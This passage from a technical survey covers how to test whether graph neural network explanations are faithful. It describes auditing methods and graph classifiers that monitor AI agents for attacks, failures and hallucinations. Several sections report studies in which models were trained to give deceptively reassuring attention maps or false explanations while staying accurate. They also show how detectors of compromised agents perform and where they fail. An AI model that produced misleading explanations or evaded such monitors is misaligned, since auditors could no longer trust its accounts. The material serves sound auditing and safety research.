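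Some runs also broke the theorem's assumption that the explanation isn't empty. Azzolin and colleagues left one SMGNN run on SST2P out of the analysis because all its scores fell to zero. On the digits and MUTAG, SMGNN sometimes gave every node a score too low to count as selected, so they rescaled the scores to obtain an explanation.

### Too little pressure and too much

Relaxing the penalty, however, can make explanations inconsistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that explanations varied between models trained from different random starting points. They blame weak pressure for conciseness, which lets irrelevant edges into the selection. Combining the explanations of several models helped, but the averaged explanation doesn't describe any single model.

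In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the penalty in SMGNN on the house-and-ring graphs. They ran the trained model on a graph, then ran it again on its own explanation and compared the two sets of edge scores. With a weak penalty, the scores that changed belonged mostly to unimportant edges. As the penalty grew, the scores of important edges also became sensitive to their surroundings. Accuracy stayed at about 95% to 97% under weaker penalties, then dropped to 93% and to 81% at the strongest setting. Their remedy lowers the score of any edge whose score changes on the second run, which requires only one extra pass through the model.

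*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can improve faithfulness by training a model to reproduce its own explanation. The red and blue example shows a limit to this idea. Suppose the extractor has selected the green node, and someone runs the model again on that node alone. The graph now has no red or blue nodes, so the rule for "at least as many red as blue" applies and the extractor selects green again. The explanation is consistent even though it includes none of the nodes that determine the class. The violet node would fail the same check, because a graph without red or blue nodes doesn't have more blue than red.

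### What moves into the extractor

This design answers part of the critique of attention. In text models, a heavily weighted word could matter little because other words' hidden states carried the same information. If a self-explainable network applies strict gates in every layer, unselected nodes can't send messages to the classifier. The classifier also starts again from the selected nodes' original features, so their vectors don't contain traces of the rest of the graph, and the selection includes everything the classifier uses. Soft gates, as in GSAT, and partly gated networks, as in GMT-lin, restrict the classifier less strongly.

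But the extractor has usually processed the whole graph before it scores anything. In GSAT, the probability for B's payment to A depends on vectors that already combine information from several accounts. Auditors therefore have the same question about the extractor's scores that they had about ordinary attention weights, namely what produced them and what information went into them. When the extractor does most of the classification itself, a full description of what the classifier received explains almost nothing about the decision.

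How much an extractor can hide depends on what it can compute. The green and violet nodes have no connections, so ordinary message passing would never bring them information about the red and blue nodes. An extractor limited to message passing would give each green or violet node the same score in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues used a network that also sends every node a summary of the whole graph in each layer, which makes the code possible. An auditor should find out how much of the graph the extractor uses to score each payment. If it uses only the records of the two accounts, it acts as a fixed filter and can't signal a conclusion about the wider network. This restriction would probably reduce accuracy on tasks where the relevance of a payment depends on the payments around it, but none of these studies measured by how much.

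*B-cos GNNs* (2026) avoids a separate extractor by using networks whose predictions split exactly into a contribution from each feature of each node. It reports explanation accuracy comparable to that of the best existing methods. Since the contributions add up to the output, they include the node's features and the sign that an attention weight lacks. However, the multipliers in that sum depend on the input graph, so a node's contribution can still reflect information from elsewhere in the graph, and the decomposition alone doesn't show how.

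## Whether an auditor can detect a false explanation

Developers can train models to show misleading attention while keeping their accuracy. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed this for text models, and Azzolin and colleagues found the same for self-explainable graph networks in 2026. A bank that wants to hide its use of customers' nationality could therefore supply a reassuring attention map. When a map comes from an interested party, an auditor needs to test it separately, because a good accuracy score doesn't show that the map is truthful.

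### Five ways to test an explanation

The 2026 study by Azzolin and colleagues groups most faithfulness tests by what they change in the graph:

| What the tester does | Usual names | The explanation passes if the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation | Fid−, probability of sufficiency | holds |
| Deletes random edges outside the explanation | RFid− | holds |
| Swaps the rest of the graph for the rest of another graph | Suf | holds |
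| Removes the explanation | Fid+, probability of necessity | changes |
| Deletes some of the explanation's edges | RFid+, Nec | changes |

The first three metrics test sufficiency and the last two test necessity. Counterfactual fidelity (CF) tests neither. It keeps the graph unchanged and replaces the model's explanation scores with random ones, as Chen and colleagues did with GSAT. If the scores matter, the output should change.

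### Why the results disagree

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues proved that, whatever changes a tester allows, there are models and graphs for which a different set of changes would move the sufficiency score from one end of its scale to the other. The same is true of the necessity score.

The experiment on this point is weaker than the proof, because the differences it found are about as large as the variation between training runs. On a set of artificial graphs, LECI, a model designed to generalise across related kinds of data, had a sufficiency score of 81 and GSAT had 78 when the tester swapped the rest of the graph and deleted edges from it. When the tester only deleted edges, the order reversed, with GSAT at 84 and LECI at 82.

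Common necessity tests also fail to penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation, as the five bank accounts show. In the one-layer GAT, E's payment to D can't affect A. One explanation for A's flag could be B's payment alone, and another could be B's payment plus E's. Removing either explanation lowers A's value from 1.45 to 0.58, so both get the same score, although half of the second is irrelevant. Deleting each edge with a fixed probability doesn't help, because the chance of deleting B's payment stays the same whatever else the explanation contains.

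Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can include any number of irrelevant edges without lowering its score on these tests, and they propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. They base that number on the average graph size in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. Deleting one edge always removes B's payment from the short explanation but does so only half the time in the long one, so padding lowers the score. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of the ranking to the top 90%, the fixed-probability score hardly changed (from 18 to 21), while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

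The result of a test can also depend on how the tester measures the model's output. Di Mauro and colleagues, who compared edge deletion with message suppression, measured the model's raw score for a class, that score's lead over the other classes, and the class probability. Their judgment of which edge ranking was better could change with the measure, and with whether they removed both directions of an edge together or separately. In another test, with GNNExplainer, the same ranking scored differently under deletion and suppression in seven of 11 combinations of dataset and model.

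Azzolin and colleagues argue that a bank or developer that certifies an explanation as faithful must disclose the settings of the metric it used. Otherwise it could choose the settings that make its explanations look best.

### Explanations known to be false

Researchers had mostly validated faithfulness metrics by checking whether they agreed with ground-truth explanations, or whether their scores got worse as explanations became more random. Neither check shows whether a metric would catch a false explanation. Azzolin and colleagues tested this in 2026 with GSAT, SMGNN and DIR models whose explanations they had deliberately made false. The explanations highlighted details with no useful information about the class, such as the green and violet nodes in the colour-counting task, background patches in images of digits, and punctuation in short texts. The models were still about as accurate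 as ordinary ones, so they must have used something else.

The researchers also tested their own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which rejects an explanation if restoring random parts of the rest of the graph changes the prediction. To compare all the metrics on one scale, they computed a rejection ratio:

$$\text{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G' \in I}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(G') \neq f(G)\}$$

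Here $D$ is a set of graphs $G$ with their explanations $R$, $I$ contains the altered graphs that the metric allows, and the last term is 1 if the model's prediction changes and 0 otherwise. One changed prediction is enough to reject an explanation. Necessity tests instead reject an explanation if any change leaves the prediction the same. Each metric could use up to 50 altered graphs per explanation, although the two removal tests allow only one. A prediction that became very uncertain also counted as changed.

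Since every explanation was false, a perfect metric would reject 100%. The ranges below cover the three models, in per cent:

| Test | Red and blue nodes | Handwritten digits | MUTAG | SST2P texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rest (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete edges outside (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
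| Delete edges inside, fixed probability (RFid+) | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Delete edges inside, fixed number (Nec) | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Randomise the scores (CF) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The dashes mark explanations that had no edges to delete. False explanations of the digits were fairly easy to detect, but on the red and blue nodes two of the three older sufficiency tests detected almost none. Deleting edges can't reveal a model that counts colours. Swapping probably failed because the new material came from a graph with the same label and so contained the same kind of evidence.

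Necessity tests are poorly suited to detecting this kind of false explanation. If the extractor signals the label with a green node, the classifier's prediction depends on that node, so removing it changes the output, even though the node had nothing to do with how the model worked out the label.

A metric that rejected every explanation would also score 100% in this benchmark, so the researchers ran a control with models whose explanations included all the evidence for the label, such as every blue node in a graph with a blue majority. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on the colour task and 1% to 7% on the digits. Removing the rest of the graph and deleting outside edges also gave low rejection rates, except on one model each (22% and 15%). But the swap test rejected 35% to 86% of the good digit explanations, so its 99% rejection rate on the false ones is much weaker evidence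 that it can tell the two apart.

On the colour task, the swap test rejected at most 3% of the false explanations and at least 76% of the good ones, nearly the reverse of the correct result. Suppose a graph has five blue nodes and three red ones, and the explanation consists of the five blue nodes. Another graph with the same label might have 40 blue nodes and 30 red ones. If the tester swaps in that graph's red nodes, the result has five blue nodes and 30 red ones, and the correct label changes. Any accurate model should then change its prediction, but the test counts this change against the explanation.

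### EST worked by hand

EST takes the largest change in the output over every subgraph that contains the explanation:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. Consider a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The model follows the colour code from the theorem on degenerate explanations. Since red nodes are at least as numerous as blue ones, the extractor selects green and the classifier predicts the negative class. The tests then give these results:

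| Change to the graph | Red | Blue | Prediction | Verdict on the green node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only green | 0 | 0 | Negative | Passes |
| Delete any edges | 3 | 2 | Negative | Passes |
| Remove green | 3 | 2 | Undecided | Passes |
| Keep green, violet and one blue | 0 | 1 | Positive | Rejected |

Keeping only green leaves no red or blue nodes, and a tie at zero still gives a negative prediction. Removing green removes the classifier's signal, so green looks both necessary and sufficient. An auditor who combined the two removal tests would call this explanation faithful. EST rejects it because restoring one blue node and the violet node reverses the prediction, even though the explanation is still in the graph.

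In practice, EST samples subgraphs at random instead of searching for the most revealing one. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. In the small graph, about 19% of such samples have more blue nodes than red, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, about 1.8% of samples do, and 50 samples have about a 59% chance of revealing the problem. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, random sampling practically never reveals it.

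This may be the main reason EST caught only about half of the false explanations on the colour task. Increasing the budget to 1,000 samples raised its rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%, but the other metrics gained little. An auditor who suspects the model compares red with blue can do much better by choosing the subgraph. Keeping green, violet and one blue node exposes the false explanation in a graph of any size.

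EST was also useful on models that nobody had manipulated. In one run with ordinary training, GSAT's explanations on the colour task were roughly one red node for the negative class and one blue node for the positive class. A single node can't show that the model compared two totals. EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, while the test that removes the rest of the graph rejected 0.9% and the test that deletes outside edges rejected none.

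### Errors in both directions

EST can reject a faithful explanation, because a partly restored graph may be unlike the training data and one odd prediction among 50 is enough for a rejection. Azzolin and colleagues accept such mistaken rejections because they consider trusting a false explanation worse. A rejection gives an auditor reason to examine the altered graph that caused it, but does not by itself prove that the provider lied.

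Explanations that are too large also pass EST. If an explanation contains all the evidence plus a hundred irrelevant edges, restoring more of the graph won't change the prediction. An explanation that covers the whole graph always passes, as GSAT's did on SST2P. An auditor should therefore consider the explanation's size along with its EST result.

In their 2026 study of self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues raise similar objections to fidelity metrics in general, which they say can favour redundant explanations. They prefer to compare explanations with human annotations where reliable ones exist. That is reasonable for comparing methods on a benchmark, but it does little to protect an auditor against a provider who knows what people expect to see.

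Azzolin and colleagues showed this with images of digits that had coloured patches in two corners, whose colour also indicated the digit. The models' explanations highlighted the digit, as a person would expect, and left out the patches. But when the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. EST rejected only 51% and 54% of these explanations, respectively, and deleting edges outside the explanation rejected 0% and 16%. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature should change that feature directly, since no general metric exposed the false explanations nearly as well as swapping the colours did.

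### Auditing from records alone

All of these tests require running the model on altered graphs, which customers and campaign groups usually can't do. They have only past decisions and the explanations that came with them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes what an auditor can verify from such records when the provider may be dishonest.

In their framework, an explanation of the decision on case $x$ has two parts: a region $Q_x$ of cases around $x$, and a simple rule $s_x$ that should match the model $f$ within that region. For example, a bank might explain a flag by saying that its model flags every account less than a month old with more than ten payers. The auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation. The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule is wrong:

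$$L(x) = \Pr\big[s_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in Q_x\big]$$

The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$.

The difficulty is that the evidence about an explanation comes from other cases in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality $\lambda$ as the probability that a random case falls within the smallest region. They prove that, for any auditing method, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

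$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of two permitted errors and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ once the tolerances are fixed. The amount of data needed therefore grows about as fast as the regions shrink.

Suppose each region covers one case in a million and the auditor has 10,000 records. The chance that another record falls in a given region is about 1%, so for about 99 explanations out of 100 the auditor has no other record to compare. Combining evidence from many regions does not always help, because the proof constructs classifiers for which a few cases per region provide no evidence.

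Such small regions are hard to avoid because a simple rule can usually match a complicated model only within a small area. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball around the point either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than one case in a billion when $d = 20$.

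These proofs concern two-class models on continuous data, not graphs, and the lower bound shows only that the auditor fails on some classifiers. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) reports further theoretical support for the negative result when the rule gives every case in the region the same label.

A subgraph explanation becomes a general rule if the provider claims that every graph containing the subgraph gets the same label. To check that claim from records, an auditor needs other graphs that contain the subgraph. Many molecules contain a hydroxyl group, so a claim about hydroxyl may be testable. But five particular accounts with particular payments may never appear together again, so the auditor may have no other graph to check. An attention map alone is even harder to check, because it implies nothing definite about any other case.

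Even with sufficient records, a rule that matches the model may mislead in some other way, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat passing this check as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are true, and that the only remaining option is a third-party auditor with more access.

### What queries add

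An auditor who can choose the inputs doesn't have to wait for similar cases to turn up. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits in which the auditor tests whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature by submitting inputs and receiving a label and an explanation for each.

The simplest way to test whether a classifier uses a particular feature doesn't require explanations. The auditor submits pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and checks whether the classifier gives the two inputs in any pair different labels. If it does so for 1% of pairs, about 300 random pairs have a 95% chance of including such a pair.

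Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, a single counterfactual explanation is enough. It gives the nearest input with a different label, which differs from the original only in features with non-zero weights. For a decision tree trained on credit data, explanations showing the path through the tree reduced the average number of queries from 905 to 54.

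Much of this advantage disappears if the provider may be lying. Suppose the labels are correct but the explanations may be false, and each explanation names a region where a stated share of cases get the same label. Checking that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. The 300 pairs would answer the original question with far less work, so they recommend ignoring such explanations when dishonesty is likely. If the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party who answers the queries.

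Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Dependence on a feature is testable in this sense, but an attention weight is not, because two classifiers that never flag anyone agree on every input and can still have completely different attention weights. An auditor who sees only labels therefore cannot confirm that the weight on B's payment is 0.61, however many queries they make. The auditor can still turn the map into a claim about outputs, such as that the model would not flag A without B's payment, and test that claim.

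### Full access and its substitutes

With the full model, an auditor can compute the attention weights instead of relying on the provider's figures. The three levels of access compare as follows:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions and explanations | Whether a stated rule holds for similar recorded cases, if there are enough | Any explanation too specific to recur |
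| Queries with chosen graphs | Removal, deletion, swapping and EST, and dependence on a suspected feature | Whether the answers come from the deployed model, and whether the reported attention weights are real |
| The full model | Attention in every layer, equal-weights tests, message suppression, and how much of the graph an extractor reads | Whether this is the deployed model |

An auditor's access can also fall between these levels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures access by the number of hidden layers an auditor can see, and studies how this trades off against the number of queries and the size of the network that carries out the audit. An auditor who could see only some layers of a graph attention network could not use GAtt, which multiplies attention weights along paths through all of them.

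Providers often deny auditors full access in order to protect their intellectual property, but cryptography offers some alternatives. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. The auditor must then trust the cryptography and the mechanism that ties the proof to the right model, rather than the provider's honesty. Such a proof could in principle establish that the deployed model gave B's payment a weight of 0.61, but not that the payment affected the decision.

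*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes another approach, in which the provider commits to a database in advance and the auditor looks up entries through private information retrieval, which hides from the provider which entries the auditor has read. The provider then can't tailor its answers to the audit.

The amount of computation required limits an audit even when the auditor has the full model. If 20 nodes lie outside an explanation, EST could restore more than a million combinations of them, before counting edges. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that shifts some of the work to the provider. The provider evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ cases to support a claim about an average, where $g$ is the size of the discrepancy that the audit must detect, and the auditor checks only about $1/g$.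 For a discrepancy of one percentage point, the provider would evaluate roughly 10,000 cases and the auditor would check 100, ignoring constants. The claim could be that a certain share of the model's explanations pass EST with a given budget. That would help a regulator assess a whole system, but a compliance officer with one disputed flag would still have to test that flag's explanation separately.

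## Graph classifiers used to monitor AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have proposed graph classifiers that flag compromised AI agents, trace a failure to the agent that caused it, and detect false statements by language models. A faithful explanation of such a classifier shows why the classifier raised a flag, not why the AI system misbehaved. "Attention" can refer to weights inside the graph classifier or inside the language model it monitors.

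### Flagging compromised agents

In *G-Safeguard*, the nodes are agents and the edges are the messages between them. A text-embedding model turns the messages into vectors. After each round of conversation, a message-passing network estimates which agents are under attack, and the system cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it flags. The message-passing step follows an earlier graph attention design that uses edge features, so it appears to use neighbour attention.

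The researchers tested the defence on simulated attacks. In a chain of agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 29% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers to commonsense questions at the start. After three rounds, the share was 46% without the defence and 28% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups. With 65 agents, the share after three rounds was 51% without it and 12% with it. But when the attack came through external tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence increased the share in all four network layouts, for example from 17% to 25% in a star-shaped network.

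G-Safeguard gives users a probability for each agent but no reason for it. An auditor could extract the network's attention weights, but would have to test them as explanations, as with any other graph attention network. Attention explained the simulated robot teams well, but those models had a single layer and a training penalty that concentrated the weights.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* presents XG-Guard, a detector intended to supply the missing reasons. It is trained only on conversations without attacks. It averages the vectors of all the agents in a conversation to get a "theme" and treats agents whose vectors are far from the theme as suspicious. It does this at two levels, with one vector for each agent's whole response and one for each token (a word or part of a word).

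Across 24 combinations of attack and network layout, XG-Guard's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.996. *BlindGuard* (2025), an earlier detector that also needs no labelled attacks, scored between 0.56 and 0.94 in the same comparison. G-Safeguard, which trains on labelled attacks, scored between 0.95 and 1.

XG-Guard's explanation is a score for each token $j$ in the response of agent $i$:

$$e_{ij} = c \cdot d(h_{ij},\, p), \qquad h_{ij} = x_{ij} + x_i + g_i$$

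Here $d$ is the distance between the token's vector $h_{ij}$ and the theme $p$, and $c$ is the covariance between the agents' response-level and token-level scores. The vector $h_{ij}$ is the sum of the token's embedding $x_{ij}$, the embedding of the whole response $x_i$, and the result of message passing $g_i$.

These scores have an advantage over attention weights because the distances go directly into the agent's final score, but they cover only part of it. For example, if an agent has a response-level score of 1.2 and a token-level score of 2.0, and $c$ is 0.5, the final score is 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.2, and the token explanation accounts for only 1.0 of that.

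The explanation also can't show another agent's influence. If agent B's message makes agent A look suspicious, it does so through $g_i$, which shifts the vectors of all A's tokens by the same amount, and the map can colour only A's words. In the tests, XG-Guard flagged the three highest-scoring agents in each conversation, so a flag on A also depended on the other agents' scores, which the map can't show either.

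The researchers checked the explanations by looking at coloured examples. XG-Guard highlighted suspicious phrases such as "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, which can store information about nearby words in a punctuation mark's vector. Similar mixing made attention misleading in text classifiers. The sensible highlights make the explanations plausible. To test whether the explanations are also faithful, researchers would have to delete the highlighted phrases from the record and score the agent again, or restore other parts of the conversation around them, as EST does.

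*PropGuard* (2026) uses a graph network to score each agent in each round. A language model then reads the messages around the highest scores to find where the attack began. In one worked example, the three attackers had a risk score of 1 throughout, while four honest agents started at 0 and reached 0.62 to 0.93 by the last round because the attackers had influenced them. A high score therefore doesn't identify the source of the attack. The language model's account of the attack may be correct, but it doesn't explain how the graph network reached its scores.

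PropGuard also corrects the messages at the source and reruns the agents downstream. This is meant to repair the conversation, but a rerun of this kind can also show whether a message influenced an agent.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Agents can also fail without an attacker. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) presents AFANet, a model built to identify the faulty agent and the type of error in a failed conversation. Each node in its graph is a turn in the conversation, and edges join consecutive turns and turns by the same agent. The node features include measures of how much a turn differs from the rest of the conversation. The standard version uses message passing without attention.

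AFANet has only about 65,000 trainable parameters and classifies a whole test set in about a second. On AEGIS-Bench, a collection of automatically generated failures, it identified faulty agents with an F1 score of 0.74. On Who&When, a benchmark it had not trained on, it scored 0.38, and several language models did better. Its F1 scores for naming both the agent and the error type were much lower, at 0.17 on AEGIS-Bench and 0.07 on Who&When.

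A version with graph attention did slightly worse at identifying agents, at 0.72 and 0.34. Even if its attention weights were faithful, they might explain little, because the edges contribute little to the predictions. Without edges, AFANet scored 0.71 and 0.32 for agents, and its score for agent and error type together on AEGIS-Bench rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. Removing the edges lowered the average over all the measures but not every individual score, although Li and colleagues conclude that it consistently harms performance.

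An edge between two consecutive turns records their order and doesn't imply that the earlier turn caused the later one.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) set a new best result on Who&When with a different approach. Language-model agents turn the record of a failed run into a graph, then navigate it to look for the critical error. The system has no graph classifier, so its explanations are the language model's stated reasoning. The paper also reports that diagnosing failed runs still relies largely on human engineers.

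### Human or machine-written assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or meets some other requirement. Companies write them for aircraft, software and AI systems. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained graph classifiers to tell whether a human or GPT-4o had written an assurance case. In each graph, the nodes are goals, strategies, pieces of evidence and other elements of the argument, and the edges show which element supports which.

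The best models classified 97% of the test cases correctly, and a graph attention network classified 94% correctly. But 61 of the 72 test cases were machine-written, so a classifier that always answered "machine" would be right 85% of the time. Its F1 score for that class would be 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the best models.

A classifier could also get most of the human-written cases right by recognising their project or format, because 39 of the 46 came from one drone project and used a different format from all the machine-written ones. GPT-4o had added the links between elements of the machine-written cases in a separate step, and Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the classifiers may have detected traces of that step. A good explanation should reveal whether a classifier relied on any of these cues.

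The study used GNNExplainer to produce explanations, even for the graph attention network, so it doesn't test attention weights. It measured whether the explanations were necessary and sufficient, with mixed results. For nodes, the average change when only the explanation remained ranged from 0.13 to 0.71 across models, where 0 is ideal. Removing highlighted edges had little effect, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the text in the nodes. If so, an attention map of the edges would have shown the part of the graph that mattered less.

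In one example, an explanation scored well on both kinds of test even though the classifier had mislabelled a human-written case as machine-written. These fidelity scores indicate that the highlighted elements affected the prediction, not that it was right, so a reviewer who took them as support for the label would wrongly conclude that a machine had written the case. An auditor could still use the explanation to investigate the error, for instance by rewording the highlighted goals and checking whether the label changes.

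### A language model's attention as a graph

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARM, a graph classifier that detects hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a language model's answer. Its input is a graph built from the language model's own attention. Each token in the prompt and the answer is a node. An edge joins two tokens if the later one gave the earlier one an attention weight above a threshold, usually 0.05, in any layer or head. The edge's features are the attention weights from all layers and heads, and each node's features are the token's attention to itself. Some versions add the language model's internal vectors.

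CHARM then applies ordinary message passing and predicts whether each token, or the whole answer, contains a hallucination. It doesn't compute attention weights of its own, so colouring its input graph by attention shows the language model's attention, not how CHARM used the graph.

None of the graph classifiers in these studies comes with its own attention weights as an explanation:

| Detector | Attention in the graph classifier | Reason given with the prediction | Check on the reason |
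|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Apparently | – | – |
| XG-Guard | Unspecified | Token anomaly scores | Coloured examples |
| AFANet | In one variant | – | – |
| Assurance-case classifiers | In the GAT version | GNNExplainer scores | Fidelity metrics |
| CHARM | None | – | – |

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on Llama 2 and Mistral, two small language models from 2023. On answers to questions about documents, CHARM's AUROC for individual tokens was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative, which used the internal vectors. On news summaries, the scores were 0.75 and 0.74. On whole answers to maths problems, CHARM scored 0.81 when it also used the internal vectors, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative without CHARM's learned message passing.

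Removing the edges and retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71 on the summaries but only from 0.82 to 0.81 on the maths problems (with internal vectors from a later layer). The connections between tokens therefore matter for some tasks, while for others most of the useful information is in the nodes.

Other detectors summarise the attention graph instead of passing messages over it. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) combines the heads of each layer into one undirected graph and uses features of its overall structure to stop incorrect tool calls before an agent executes them. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the graph's structure changes from layer to layer. Both methods can predict errors from attention without identifying which tokens mattered.

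### Three questions about one flagged word

Suppose a document says that a company opened in 1998, a language model writes "1989", and CHARM flags that token. An auditor might ask three questions, each of which needs a different experiment:

| Question | What to change | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Does the language model's attention reflect its own computation? | The sentences it attended to, compared with other sentences | Whether removing the most attended ones affects the answer most |
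| Does an explanation of CHARM reflect CHARM? | Edges and features in CHARM's input graph | CHARM's score for "1989" |
| Why did the language model write "1989"? | The document, the instructions or the model's internal vectors | Whether it now writes "1998" |

Answering one question doesn't answer the others. For example, deleting the edge from "1989" to "1998" in the input graph might remove CHARM's flag but would leave the language model's answer unchanged.

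In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of attention graphs, which can reveal bottlenecks in the flow of information. They found that hallucinated answers tend to have tokens that attend heavily to themselves, attention spread thinly over earlier text, or too much information passing through a few connections, especially in the last layer. They describe this as impaired sharing of context. The pattern may well contribute to hallucinations, but even a strong association isn't enough to explain a mistake with confidence, because both the pattern and the hallucinations could result from something else.

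### How attention can predict what it doesn't cause

A detector needs only a statistical link between attention and errors. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, 200 about confusing documents and 800 about clear ones. Its attention is flat for 80% of the confusing documents and 10% of the clear ones. It gives a false answer for half of the confusing documents and 5% of the clear ones. Among documents of the same kind, flat attention does not affect the chance of a false answer.

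There are then 240 answers with flat attention, of which 84 (35%) are false. Of the other 760 answers, 56 (about 7%) are false. Flat attention is a useful warning sign because answers with it are almost five times as likely to be false. But forcing the model to concentrate its attention would not correct any answers, because the confusing documents cause both the flat attention and the errors.

Lookback Lens, an earlier detector that CHARM can imitate, computes a ratio for every attention head at each token in an answer. The ratio is $P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the head's average attention to tokens in the prompt and $R$ is its average attention to earlier tokens in the answer. If $P$ is 0.002 and $R$ is 0.006, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio may correlate with answers that ignore the document in the prompt, whether or not the head influenced the answer.

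Dangal and Shakya reached a similar view after shifting attention in language models with little benefit. They call the average decline of attention with distance "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". Their measurements also show how averages of attention can mislead. In one LLaMA model, attention at a distance of 100 tokens appeared 3.7 times as high as at five tokens, because some of the sampled positions fell on the start of the text, which draws a lot of attention whatever it contains. They excluded that distance, but a detector could learn from such an effect without anyone noticing.

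Signals that rest on a common cause can also weaken in settings where that cause is rarer or works differently. When Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on news summaries, its AUROC was 0.64 if they had trained it on document questions and 0.75 if they had trained it on summaries. On document questions, its AUROC was 0.66 after training on summaries and 0.75 after training on document questions. The language model was the same throughout, so CHARM had apparently learned patterns partly specific to the task.

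### Training attention to explain

Attention can also become a good guide to what influenced a language model, if researchers calibrate it against experiments. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the attention from each head as a separate feature. Their method, AT2, scores a sentence or other source $s$ in the prompt as

$$w_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

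where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the source while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ says how far to rely on that head. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of many prompts and recorded how much less likely the original answer became.

The heads' coefficients can change which source ranks first. Suppose one head gives sentence X a weight of 0.6 and sentence Y 0.1, while another gives X 0.1 and Y 0.8. In a plain average, Y ranks first, with 0.45 to X's 0.35. If the experiments support a coefficient of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, X ranks first, with 0.55 to Y's 0.17.

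Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effect of removing more parts at random. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, even where a plain average of attention was quite inaccurate.

AT2 and CHARM use much the same input but learn to predict different things. AT2 learns to predict how removing part of the prompt changes the language model's output, so its scores are evidence about what influenced the model. CHARM learns to predict whether an annotator would mark a token as false, and its training doesn't reward it for finding what influenced the model. A detector's training objective and the experiments that tested it therefore matter more than whether it uses attention.

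### Tracing a poisoned tool call

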